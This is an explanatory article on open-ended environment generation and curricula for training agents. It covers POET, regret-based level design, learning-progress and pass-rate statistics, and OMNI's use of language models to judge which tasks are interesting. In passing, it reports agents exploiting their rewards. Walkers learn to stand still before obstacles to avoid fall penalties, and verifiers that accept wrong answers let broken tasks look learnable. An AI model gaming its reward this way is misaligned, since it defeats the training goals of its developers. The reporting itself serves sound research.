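# Open-ended environment generation guided by model judgments of interestingness

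## What is open-ended environment generation?

Open-ended environment generation is a way of training artificial agents in which software keeps generating new settings and goals for the agents to learn from. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting, receiving a score and adjusting. People have usually built training environments by hand, such as a board game, a maze or a simulated robot on a floor. Since about 2023, several research groups have used foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data such as text or images, for part of this work. A foundation model can propose a task, judge whether it is worth training on, and write the program that simulates it. The process is called open-ended because it is meant to keep producing things that are new and that an agent can still learn from.

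### A walker on an obstacle course

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross obstacle courses in a two-dimensional world. The robot has four motorised joints. Ten range-finders measure the ground ahead, and 14 further readings give the robot's tilt, speed, joint positions and contact with the ground. A small neural network takes in these 24 numbers and puts out four, one per joint, and does so up to 2,000 times in a single attempt. On each step the robot earns

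130 × (distance gained) − 5 × (change in hull angle) − 0.00035 × (torque applied),

except that a fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. The network starts with random weights. To improve it, the researchers' program tries 512 slightly altered versions of the weights and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well.

This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The *environment* is the terrain plus the physics that determines what each joint movement does. A *task* is a goal within an environment and a way to score success; here the goal is to reach the far end. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step. The *verifier* is the program or model that scores an attempt. Here it accepts a crossing only if the robot reaches the far end with a total reward of at least 230, which rules out very inefficient walking. A *curriculum* is an ordering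 of tasks in which earlier ones prepare the agent for later ones, such as flat ground, then low stumps, then high stumps.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal definition. An environment consists of a set of hidden states, a set of actions, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and rules that determine the probability of each next state, the reward, and what the agent observes. The agent looks for the way of acting that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the current reward and the later terms are future rewards, each counting for less than the one before. The same definition covers agents built on language models, whose actions are stretches of text or calls to software tools. Their observations may be web pages or the output of programs, and their reward often depends on whether the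 final answer is correct.

### Why a fixed or random supply of tasks fails

Once the walker crosses a course well on every attempt, more practice there is nearly worthless. The reason is clear in group relative policy optimization, a common training method for language models. The model attempts one task several times, and attempt *i* receives credit of roughly (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt succeeds, every rᵢ equals μ and all the credits are zero, so the model has little to learn from the task. The same happens if every attempt fails. As an agent improves, it masters more of the tasks in any fixed collection, and fewer of them remain useful for training. Li and colleagues offer this mismatch as a main reason for moving from static datasets to environments that change with the learner.

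When reward comes in small steps, as the walker's does, a hopeless task can be worse than useless because it can teach the wrong behavior. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on courses with wide gaps, rough slopes or high stumps, with five runs per course. The best total rewards were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, respectively, far below the 230 needed. The walkers learned to go as far as the first serious obstacle and stand still until time ran out, which avoided the penalty for falling.

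Generating tasks at random does not solve this problem. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that in a rich environment, most randomly drawn tasks are likely to be impossible or currently too hard for the agent. Discarding those still leaves an unlimited number of learnable but pointless tasks. The paper's example is an agent that forever rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) adds that the problem gets worse as the generator gets more freedom, because a larger space of possible environments can contain more trivial and redundant ones.

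In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. This produced superhuman play at Go, but the board and the rules stay fixed. Clune (2019) therefore concludes in *AI-GAs* that no amount of self-play in Go or virtual soccer will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

### Novel and learnable, but to whom?

So a generator has to keep producing tasks that are new without drifting into noise. The most widely used formal statement of that requirement comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system puts out a sequence of artifacts, which might be environments, trained agents or scientific papers. An observer watches and tries to predict what will come. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The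 system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

- *Novelty.* For any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stopped learning at t would sooner or later meet something harder to predict than anything so far.
- *Learnability.* For any T and any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

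A television showing random static lacks novelty, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the static has nothing more to discover. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated kinds of noise, the system has plenty of novelty but lacks learnability, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Both conditions depend on the observer, so a system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could find each design new but would never grasp the principles. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand the designs but find nothing new in them. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs new and learn from them, so the system is open-ended only for the student. Whether a system is open-ended can also change over time. AdA, an agent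 that Google DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a 3D world, keeps surprising a human observer for about a month of training, after which the novelty levels off. The definition has no separate term for interestingness. It treats as interesting whatever the observer's measure of error takes into account.

"Learnable" in this definition concerns an observer who predicts a sequence, whereas in work on training agents, a learnable task is one that the agent has not mastered but can reach at its present skill. A system can satisfy either sense without the other. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, also object that an agent may produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They propose measuring the information that improvement requires. Their "bit-equivalent" of a reward level is the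 least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity, averaged over time, growing in proportion to time. An environment with a fixed set of n actions cannot be open-ended, because identifying one action takes at most log n units of information, however much the agent observes.

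The objection is a good one, and Hughes and colleagues concede a related point, that novelty and learnability do not guarantee coverage of a problem. For example, simple strategies that amateurs can learn have beaten reimplementations of a superhuman Go program. But the replacement is not yet usable for most purposes. Zhu and Van Roy prove their results only for bandits, which are simpler than even a walker's obstacle course. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs, and its choices change nothing in the world.

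### From POET to "Darwin Completeness"

Wang and colleagues built their walker for POET, a system that generates its own courses. POET maintains a list of courses, each paired with a walker that trains on it, starting with one flat course and one untrained walker. At intervals, it copies courses whose walkers score 200 or more and alters the copies slightly, for instance by widening the gaps. It keeps a new course only if the walker inherited from the parent course scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones. It also keeps testing walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker whenever another does better.

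These exchanges mattered a great deal. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouching shuffle. Its descendant, on a course with small stumps, had to stand up to jump. When the program moved that descendant back to the flat course, it reached a score of 349, against 309 for the croucher after the same amount of training. With exchanges switched off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest class. A conventional curriculum that raised the difficulty step by step towards a chosen course, with the same computing budget, often solved courses in the easiest class but fell well short on the two harder classes. That comparison gives POET an advantage, since the target courses were ones it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm with no preset target needs some analysis after the fact.

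POET built every course from five kinds of setting (stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness), so once a walker can cross all the courses these settings allow, there are no new challenges left to generate. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), also says the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

Clune, one of POET's senior authors, placed the system in a larger research programme on what he calls AI-generating algorithms, which learn how to produce general AI instead of relying on people to assemble it from parts. Such an algorithm would need to learn the network's architecture, learn the learning algorithm, and generate effective learning environments. He thought the last was the least studied and probably the hardest. He cited biological evolution as evidence that this approach can work, because it produced human minds from a simple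 procedure, though with an amount of computation nobody could repeat.

Clune proposed that an environment generator should be "Darwin Complete", meaning that its way of describing environments can express any possible learning environment. The term is an analogy with Turing-complete computers. POET's settings clearly do not meet this standard. Program code is a natural candidate, and Faldor and colleagues used it. But the more environments a generator can express, the harder it is to choose which ones to generate, and Clune admitted that he did not know what a generator should be rewarded for. His best suggestion was to favour environments that agents from earlier environments learn faster than beginners do, and in which there is still something to learn. Zhang and colleagues later had a foundation model judge what is interesting, on the grounds that it has absorbed a great deal of human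 writing about what is interesting and what is dull.

### The common loop

Systems that generate environments and train agents on them mostly share six steps. The order varies, and some systems judge a task twice, before and after building it.

| Step | In POET | In systems built on foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Alter a course whose walker does well | A language model describes a new task, with earlier tasks as examples |
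| Judge | Score between 50 and 300; priority to unfamiliar courses | A model rates novelty and worth, or a statistic estimates what the agent can learn |
| Build | Enter the settings in a fixed simulator | A model writes code or acts as the environment itself |
| Train | Adjust the walker's network | Reinforcement learning |
| Check | Far end reached, total of 230 or more | A generated program or another model acts as verifier |
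| Store | A capped list that drops its oldest courses | An archive of past tasks, sometimes including failures |

Generation is a loop because each new proposal starts from the archive. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), for example, the program picks a parent level from the archive by how learnable it is, and a foundation model then writes a new level in Python, given the parent and the agent's current competence. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026) calls this kind of generation closed-loop, in contrast to open-loop methods, which generate environments without regard to the agent's performance. A survey of environments for language-model agents, *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), summarizes the cycle as task generation, task execution and feedback.

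### Three ways to build a world

Current systems differ most in how they build environments. One approach is to write them as code. The program records exactly where everything is, so a verifier can check, for example, whether a ball crossed a line. The rules also stay the same over time, so they apply consistently whenever the same action is taken in the same state. The drawback is that a person or a model has to write correct code for every object and rule.

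Another way is to generate video. A world model, which is a learned model that predicts what happens after an action, generates each new frame in response to the player's controls. *Genie* (2024) introduced a model of the same name that learned to do this from video alone, but it could hold only 16 frames in memory and ran at about one frame per second. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) reports that Genie 3 reached 24 frames per second in 2025, with minutes of coherent play. Such a world has no list of objects for a verifier to check, so success has to be judged from the picture. Hughes and colleagues suggest pairing world models with learned models of reward.

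The remaining route is to have a language model simulate the environment. The agent sends a command, and the model writes the reply that a database or a booking site might have given, so nobody needs to build either one. *EnvScaler* (2026), which takes the programming route, lists the drawbacks: the model makes things up, contradicts itself and doesn't track the state reliably.

None of these methods of construction determines whether a world is worth building, and the best-known systems differ on whether they include a way to judge this. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use a *model of interestingness*, a foundation model prompted to judge whether a task is novel and worthwhile given the tasks already tried. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, this model is a proxy observer. It steers the system from inside on behalf of people outside, and the quality of its judgments limits how interesting the output can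 be to them. POET has a formula for unfamiliarity and a range of acceptable scores, but no test of whether a course is worthwhile. Genie has none of these. It generates a world from a prompt, and its designers only briefly addressed training agents in such worlds. Faldor and colleagues group it with work that creates levels without adapting them to an agent's progress.

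## How can a system tell which tasks an agent can learn next?

A training system has to infer from an agent's scores whether a task is within the agent's reach but not yet mastered, because nobody can observe this directly. Researchers have tried several statistics, and each gives wrong results for some kinds of task.

### Success thresholds

The simplest approach is POET's rule, which keeps a course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. For tasks that end in success or failure, the rule becomes *a* < *p* < *b*, where *p* is the agent's success rate and a person picks the limits *a* and *b*. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) object that POET wastes a good deal of computation because it must generate many courses and test agents on them, then discard those outside the hand-set range.

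*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a worse problem with choosing tasks by fixed limits on success rate, using an example from the video game Minecraft. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of attempts, its success rate can never exceed 20%, even once it has mastered the task. A system that trains on every task with a success rate between 10% and 90% would therefore keep practising jungle planks forever. The sensible limits also vary from task to task and shift as the agent improves.

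### Regret

Regret is the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have earned. Work on this idea speaks of *levels*, meaning particular configurations of an environment, such as one layout of a maze. On a level θ, the regret of an agent with policy π (its way of choosing actions) is

Regret(π, θ) = U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U is the expected total reward and π\* is the best possible policy for that level.

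Dennis and colleagues show that a generator trained only to make the agent fail learns to build mazes whose goal no agent can reach. Such a maze has zero regret because even the best policy fails there. A maze that the agent already solves optimally also has zero regret, so a generator that maximises regret should settle on levels that are hard but possible.

Because π\* is unknown, Dennis and colleagues' system, PAIRED, substitutes a second agent for it. A generator builds a maze, and the agent in training (the protagonist) and its rival (the antagonist) each attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this number, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. If training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy, the protagonist succeeds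 on every solvable level. The proof assumes that a single policy could solve all of these levels and that rewards for success are well above rewards for failure.

Nothing guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium, and the generator has a hard learning problem of its own, since it gets one score for a long series of building decisions. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, avoid the problem by not training a generator at all. Their method draws levels at random and decides which ones the agent should revisit. It relies on the agent's *value function* V, a learned forecast of the reward still to come. At each step the error in that forecast is

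δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward, γ is the discount factor and sₜ is the state. A level's score is the average size of these errors over an attempt, after each step's error has been combined with discounted errors from later steps. The reasoning is that an agent expects to fail on a level far beyond it, and does fail, so the errors are small. They are large on levels at the edge of its ability, where results keep changing. The method favours high-scoring levels but also returns to levels it has not visited for a while, because old scores describe an agent that no longer exists. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, it improved results on unseen levels in 10 games.

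Later versions turned the score into an estimate of regret. *Positive value loss* counts only cases where the agent did better than it predicted. *Maximum Monte Carlo* averages R_max − V(sₜ) over an attempt, where R_max is the highest reward the agent has obtained on the level.

Drawing levels at random works poorly when the space of levels is large, since few random levels will suit a capable agent. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, makes small edits, such as adding or removing a block in a maze, to levels that already have high estimated regret. It scores each edited level by positive value loss and keeps it if the score is high enough. On the walker's terrain, it reached levels about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05% of the environment interactions. The method assumes that a small edit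 changes regret only a little, which can be false. For example, if a locked door is moved by one square, an agent that could cross the maze directly may now have to find a key first.

### How regret estimates mislead

Random rewards can make a regret estimate high even when the agent has nothing to learn. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent does. True regret is zero because every policy averages 0.5. But the highest observed reward will soon be 1, so an estimate that subtracts the average from the maximum will stay near 0.5 however long the agent trains. Kanitscheider and colleagues raise this objection to regret-based curricula in general. It also applies to PAIRED's formula, which compares one agent's best attempt with another's average.

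The estimates can also favour levels that the agent already solves. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) collected 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that mastered levels often scored about the same as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause. Both scores depend on its forecasts, which are poor because the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

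*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason. Positive value loss gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than it forecast, and Maximum Monte Carlo works only if the agent has made at least one good attempt. The agent is unlikely to do either on the hardest levels. The paper's replacement gives high scores to levels where the agent reached a promising position and then did badly, using the highest forecast during the attempt as a sign of what was possible. This finds harder levels, but a forecast that is too high can give a high score to a level that nobody can solve, so the method sets the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

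Unsolvable levels also distort simpler scores. Rutherford and colleagues tried ranking levels by 1 − *p*, the agent's failure rate. When they admitted only solvable levels, this score was nearly the same as exact regret and worked about as well as anything they tested. Without that filter it performed badly, because unsolvable levels have the highest failure rate.

Even exact regret does not reliably show which tasks an agent can learn next. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal at opposite ends. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching the other end. Because it can only guess, its average reward is 0, and its regret stays at 1 in both mazes. The reward for solving an ordinary maze is 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9.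 A generator that maximises regret will therefore end up choosing only the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, even if it could still improve in the ordinary ones.

### Learning progress

Kanitscheider and colleagues track how an agent's success rate changes instead of how high it is. Their system keeps a moving average of the success rate on each task, *p*_fast, and smooths it again to get a slower average, *p*_slow. Learning progress is the gap between them:

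LP = |*p*_fast − *p*_slow|.

When the agent starts to improve, the fast average rises before the slow one and a gap opens between them. The gap closes as the slow average catches up after improvement stops. For jungle planks, both averages settle at 20% and the task correctly drops out of the curriculum. The coin toss also scores close to zero, apart from noise.

The absolute value of the change in success rate matters because agents forget. In a version that counted only improvements, the agent would get better at some task on the surface, practise there more, and lose its underground skills without the curriculum responding to the loss. With the absolute value, the agent also gets more practice on tasks where its success rate is falling.

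In the Minecraft experiment, the agent had to fetch one of 107 items on request, and an item counted as learned if the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time. With tasks sampled uniformly at random, the agent learned 17 items. Adding a bonus for obtaining items it had not yet learned to fetch reliably raised the total to about 70, and replacing uniform sampling with the learning-progress curriculum raised it to 82. The curriculum therefore accounts for only part of the improvement. Each result comes from a single run, which took 21 days on 32 GPUs.

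A rise from 1% to 10% usually says more about a new skill than a rise from 90% to 99%, so the method reweights success rates before taking the difference. Zhang and colleagues, who adapted it for OMNI, use

f(*p*) = 0.9*p* / (*p* + 0.1(1 − 2*p*)).

Under this formula, the rise from 1% to 10% counts nearly 40 times as much as the rise from 90% to 99%. The reweighting has a side effect. If random button-pressing succeeds 40% of the time, the task starts with a high success rate and gets little weight, although the agent has learned nothing. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by first replacing the agent's success rate *t* with

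(*t* − *t*_random) / (1 − *t*_random),

where *t*_random is the success rate of an agent that acts at random. In the example, an agent at 40% now scores 0 and an agent at 70% scores 0.5. Over ten runs in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, the correction raised both the average success rate and the number of tasks learned.

Learning progress is measured by comparing past success rates, which a new task doesn't have. This is the measure's main weakness in a system that keeps inventing tasks. It also mostly reflects noise over a short window and misses recent changes over a long one. A task that the agent has never solved shows no progress, however close the agent may be to a first success.

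### The pass rate times its complement

Rutherford and colleagues use a statistic that needs no history and no value function. If *p* is the pass rate, the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, then

learnability = *p*(1 − *p*).

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is zero for tasks that the agent always or never passes and peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. One way to read it is that *p* is how often the agent gets a success to learn from, and 1 − *p* is how much the agent could still gain. The product is also the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1, which is how *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) writes it. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of rewards instead when success can be partial.

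Their method tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), and trains the agent on a mixture of these and new random levels before repeating the search. They tested each method's agent on 10,000 random solvable levels and compared the agents on the levels where each did worst. Their method did best on this test in navigation and in the standard maze environment. In single-robot navigation, though, all methods performed similarly when averaged over every level, so the gain there was in reliability on hard levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses the same score to select levels.

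The statistic has the same problem as thresholds. A coin toss has a pass rate of one half, so it gets the highest score. Jungle planks would always score 0.16. Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, which excludes such cases, but much of what people want agents to do isn't deterministic.

It also gives zero to every task that is possible but not yet solved. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this flaw and trains a classifier to predict which settings are feasible. In practice, tasks that the agent sometimes solves can also get zero, because the system has to estimate *p* from a limited number of attempts. An agent with a true pass rate of 2% on a task will fail ten times in a row 82% of the time, making the task look impossible.

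### Groups that teach nothing

In language-model training, the connection between pass rate and learning is unusually direct. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a group of attempts that all get the same score teaches the model nothing. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, a group of *n* contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a group of two, the chance of a mixed result is 2*p*(1 − *p*), twice the score above. That chance rises quickly as the group grows, even for hard tasks.

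| Pass rate | *p*(1 − *p*) | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 94% | over 99% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 15% | 73% |

At a pass rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of 8 are wasted, compared with 27% of groups of 64. A lone success receives a large credit, about 2.6 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64.

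These figures help explain what developers ask for. Barber and Denain gathered answers for Epoch AI, a research organisation, from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training environments. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One founder was wary of tasks with a 0% pass rate, because they may be impossible, unless a person had solved them without seeing the answer. Another interviewee thought some of these tasks were useful when mixed with tasks at 5% and 30%, because the model can become able to solve them as it improves. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might replace it with a harder one.

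This band is skewed toward hard tasks. Measured by *p*(1 − *p*), a task at 70% is about ten times as learnable as a task at 2%, yet these developers would keep the 2% task and might retire the 70% one. Like Kanitscheider and colleagues' reweighting, this preference favors new abilities over improving old ones. It is practical for developers with enough computing power for large groups. But the figures are rules of thumb from interviews, and no interviewee reported an experiment comparing one band with another.

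### Predicting the pass rate

Measuring a pass rate requires repeated attempts, and 64 attempts at an agent task that runs for hours use a lot of compute. Several groups have tried to predict the pass rate instead.

*ThinkPrior* (2026) has another model attempt each task before training starts, checks its answers, and uses the results as a first estimate of the learner's pass rate, *p*. It then updates the estimate with results from training. The method also accounts for the uncertainty in this estimate. If the learner is known to pass a task half the time, the expected value of *p*(1 − *p*) is nearly 0.25. If the pass rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%, its average is still one half, but the expected value of *p*(1 − *p*) falls to 0.17. The method more than halved the number of uninformative groups early in training. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards such groups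 and samples again, it reached the same accuracy on a mathematics test with 10.6% fewer attempts, a modest reduction.

The predictor can also learn during training. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) trains a small model this way, and the model's ranking of problems by difficulty became reliable within a few training steps, well before the learner had seen every problem once.

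Predicting difficulty from a task's description alone is much harder. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, used results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks, in areas such as coding and web navigation. They first estimated an ability θ for each agent and a difficulty β for each task, so that the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)). An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. They then tried to predict β without running any agent, by having a language model reason about the task in writing and using smaller models to measure how predictable each successive word of that reasoning was.

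Combined with other features of the description, this gave a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured difficulty, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. The correlation fell to 0.23 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen. By their estimate, the prediction uses about 25 times fewer tokens than running each task ten times. At that accuracy, it could help sort new tasks that resemble old ones, but it would give little guidance to a generator producing unfamiliar tasks.

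### Sound rewards and worthwhile tasks

All these measures depend on the reward the environment returns. If a verifier rejects correct answers, the pass rate is zero and the task looks too hard, and if it accepts wrong answers, a broken task can look learnable. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to such exploits above every other quality of an environment, but a pass rate between 3% and 70% is not evidence that an environment resists them.

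Krsteski and Meyer suggest comparing a task's measured difficulty with its predicted difficulty as a partial check. They tested this on two software tasks that OpenAI had already audited. One lacked information the agent needed and was much harder than predicted, with a 9% success rate. The other, which showed signs that models had seen it in training, was easier than predicted, with a 72% success rate. Both differences are in the expected direction, but two known cases can't show how often the check would catch a problem no one had already found. The check also requires the agent to attempt the task, which prediction was meant to avoid.

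The reward contains no information about whether a task is worth learning. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities. Yet a mathematics problem and a software repair with the same history of passes and failures would get the same learning progress and the same *p*(1 − *p*). Zhang and colleagues' endless silverware arrangements could score just as well.

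## Can a foundation model judge which tasks are interesting?

Success rates can't show whether a task is worth learning. Before foundation models, researchers tried to measure this with formulas, mostly by rewarding an agent or a generator for novelty. These formulas run into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, an agent rewarded for new behaviour can score well by producing many behaviours that differ only superficially. People often recognise an interesting task even though nobody can define what makes it interesting, so in 2023 Zhang and colleagues designed OMNI to use a foundation model's judgment instead of a formula.

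### How OMNI filters tasks

OMNI gives each task a sampling weight based on learning progress. A language model then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring ones, and OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks start with equal weights, this filter raises the share of practice the agent spends on interesting tasks from 14% to 99%.

The prompt includes the goal that the agent should learn as many different skills as possible, along with a list of the tasks it already does well. The model must answer true or false for each of the other tasks. The prompt also includes worked examples. In one, the agent can already collect wood, and "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" are labeled boring, while "make stone sword" is labeled interesting.

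The sorting runs in rounds:

1. The program takes the unsorted task with the highest success rate and puts it on the interesting list.
2. The model marks which of the remaining tasks would be boring for an agent that can do everything on that list.
3. The program repeats both steps until it has sorted every task.

If the agent is best at collecting wood, that task goes on the list first, and the model rules out collecting two to ten pieces. Placing a table might come next. In this version of OMNI, a task therefore counts as interesting if the model hasn't ruled it out as too similar to another task, and the model never picks a task for its merits.

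### Tests in three simulated worlds

Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks in the game Crafter as interesting, such as collecting iron or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeat the interesting ones with a number attached ("collect 7 wood"), and 1,023 unreachable tasks, which the program always counts as failed. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting.

BabyAI is a grid of four small rooms containing coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. A task is a chain of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door, which gives 1,364 kinds of task. GPT-4 judged which tasks were interesting.

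The third test used AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen, and had no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 received the tasks the agent did well and those it failed, then proposed three new ones with code to check whether the agent completed them. For "pick up the knife", the code checks that the knife is in view and then that the agent is holding it.

The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI and 60% in the kitchen. The "oracle" is a version of OMNI in which a hand-written list replaces the language model.

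| Test | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, with repeats | 4 | 55 | 82 | About the same as OMNI |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 | About the same as OMNI |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 | None |
| Crafter, with repeats and compounds | 6 | 67 | 96 | 101 |
| Crafter, with repeats and synonyms | 80 | 302 | 307 | 389 |

In the main Crafter test, OMNI's agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone and 3 for uniform sampling. It also learned more of the boring tasks than the learning-progress agent, although it rarely practised them, presumably because an agent that reliably collects one piece of wood can also collect several. In BabyAI the improvement was statistically significant but small, at 8 tasks out of 1,364.

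The kitchen result is weak evidence that GPT-4 can judge interestingness. The two baselines drew random tasks that could require up to ten conditions in sequence, and most were too hard for the agent. GPT-4 took the agent's current abilities into account when proposing tasks. No comparison used tasks that were easy but dull, so the gap between 13 and 2 could be due entirely to GPT-4's ability to judge difficulty.

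### What counted as boring

The oracle gives full weight to the tasks that the experimenters consider interesting and 0.001 of the weight to the rest. OMNI closely matched the oracle in Crafter, which shows that GPT-3 could reproduce the experimenters' classification. But the experimenters had defined boring tasks as numerical repeats, and the prompt included examples of that rule. The BabyAI prompt similarly included examples with explanations that recombinations of known instructions are not interesting.

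In the main Crafter setting, where the only boring tasks were repeats, a simpler method performed as well as OMNI. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with sentence embeddings, which turn each task description into a list of numbers so that a program can group similar descriptions. A task counted as boring if it was in the same group as one already on the interesting list. OMNI's result in this setting therefore requires only the ability to recognize that "collect 2 wood" resembles "collect wood".

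In a harder test, the experimenters added compound tasks to the boring ones by pairing every two interesting tasks, as in "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". OMNI clearly outperformed the embedding version and came close to the oracle. Embeddings can overrate a compound task because its description is longer and differs from the others, whereas GPT-3 could take into account that the agent already did both halves well. This result is the study's best evidence that a language model adds something a text-similarity score lacks.

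GPT-3's judgments about synonymous tasks were wrong for the agent being trained. It marked "gather wood" as boring for an agent that could already "collect wood", as most people probably would. But this agent received each task as an unordered set of words and had no prior knowledge of English, so it had to learn the two instructions separately. Across all interesting and boring tasks, OMNI did hardly better than learning progress alone. After the researchers added to the prompt that the agent did not understand language, the number of tasks learned rose from 307 to 393, level with the oracle.

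The study introduces synonymous tasks as another kind of boring task, but its oracle classes them as interesting because this agent needed to practise them. What humans find interesting can therefore differ from what an agent needs to practise. Comparing OMNI with the oracle revealed the problem, but a system that keeps inventing tasks would have no oracle. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 revised their judgments when the prompt included the agent's different success rates on synonymous tasks, so a model might be able to correct some of these errors from data.

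Together, the experiments show that a language model can recognise redundant tasks when the prompt describes the agent well enough. They don't test the long-run value of the tasks labelled interesting, because every score counts success on tasks from the same set and none measures whether those tasks prepared the agent for anything outside it.

### Do models and people find the same problems interesting?

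If a model trained on human writing inherits human taste, its ratings of interest should match people's. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested this with mathematics problems. They recruited 63 people online to rate how interesting and difficult problems were, on scales from 0 to 100. The 18 problems came mostly from American school competitions or were variants of competition problems. Twelve language models rated the same set.

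The best models matched the average human ratings about as well as another group of people would. The squared correlation between a model's ratings and the human averages ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 depending on the model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers compared one half of the people with the other half, they got 0.72.

The spread of the models' ratings was less humanlike. The researchers measured this by calculating how far the ratings of a problem would have to move, on average, to turn the models' distribution into the human one. Two halves of the human group differed from each other by 9.5 points. The closest single model, the small Mistral 7B, differed from the human group by 12.4 points, and OpenAI's o3 by 21.9. A pool of four models differed by 9.1.

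Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, also tied interest to difficulty more closely than people did. The squared correlation between interest and difficulty was 0.9 or higher for these models, compared with 0.47 for the average participant. A judge whose ratings of interest closely follow difficulty would add little to a system like OMNI, which already estimates difficulty from the agent's results.

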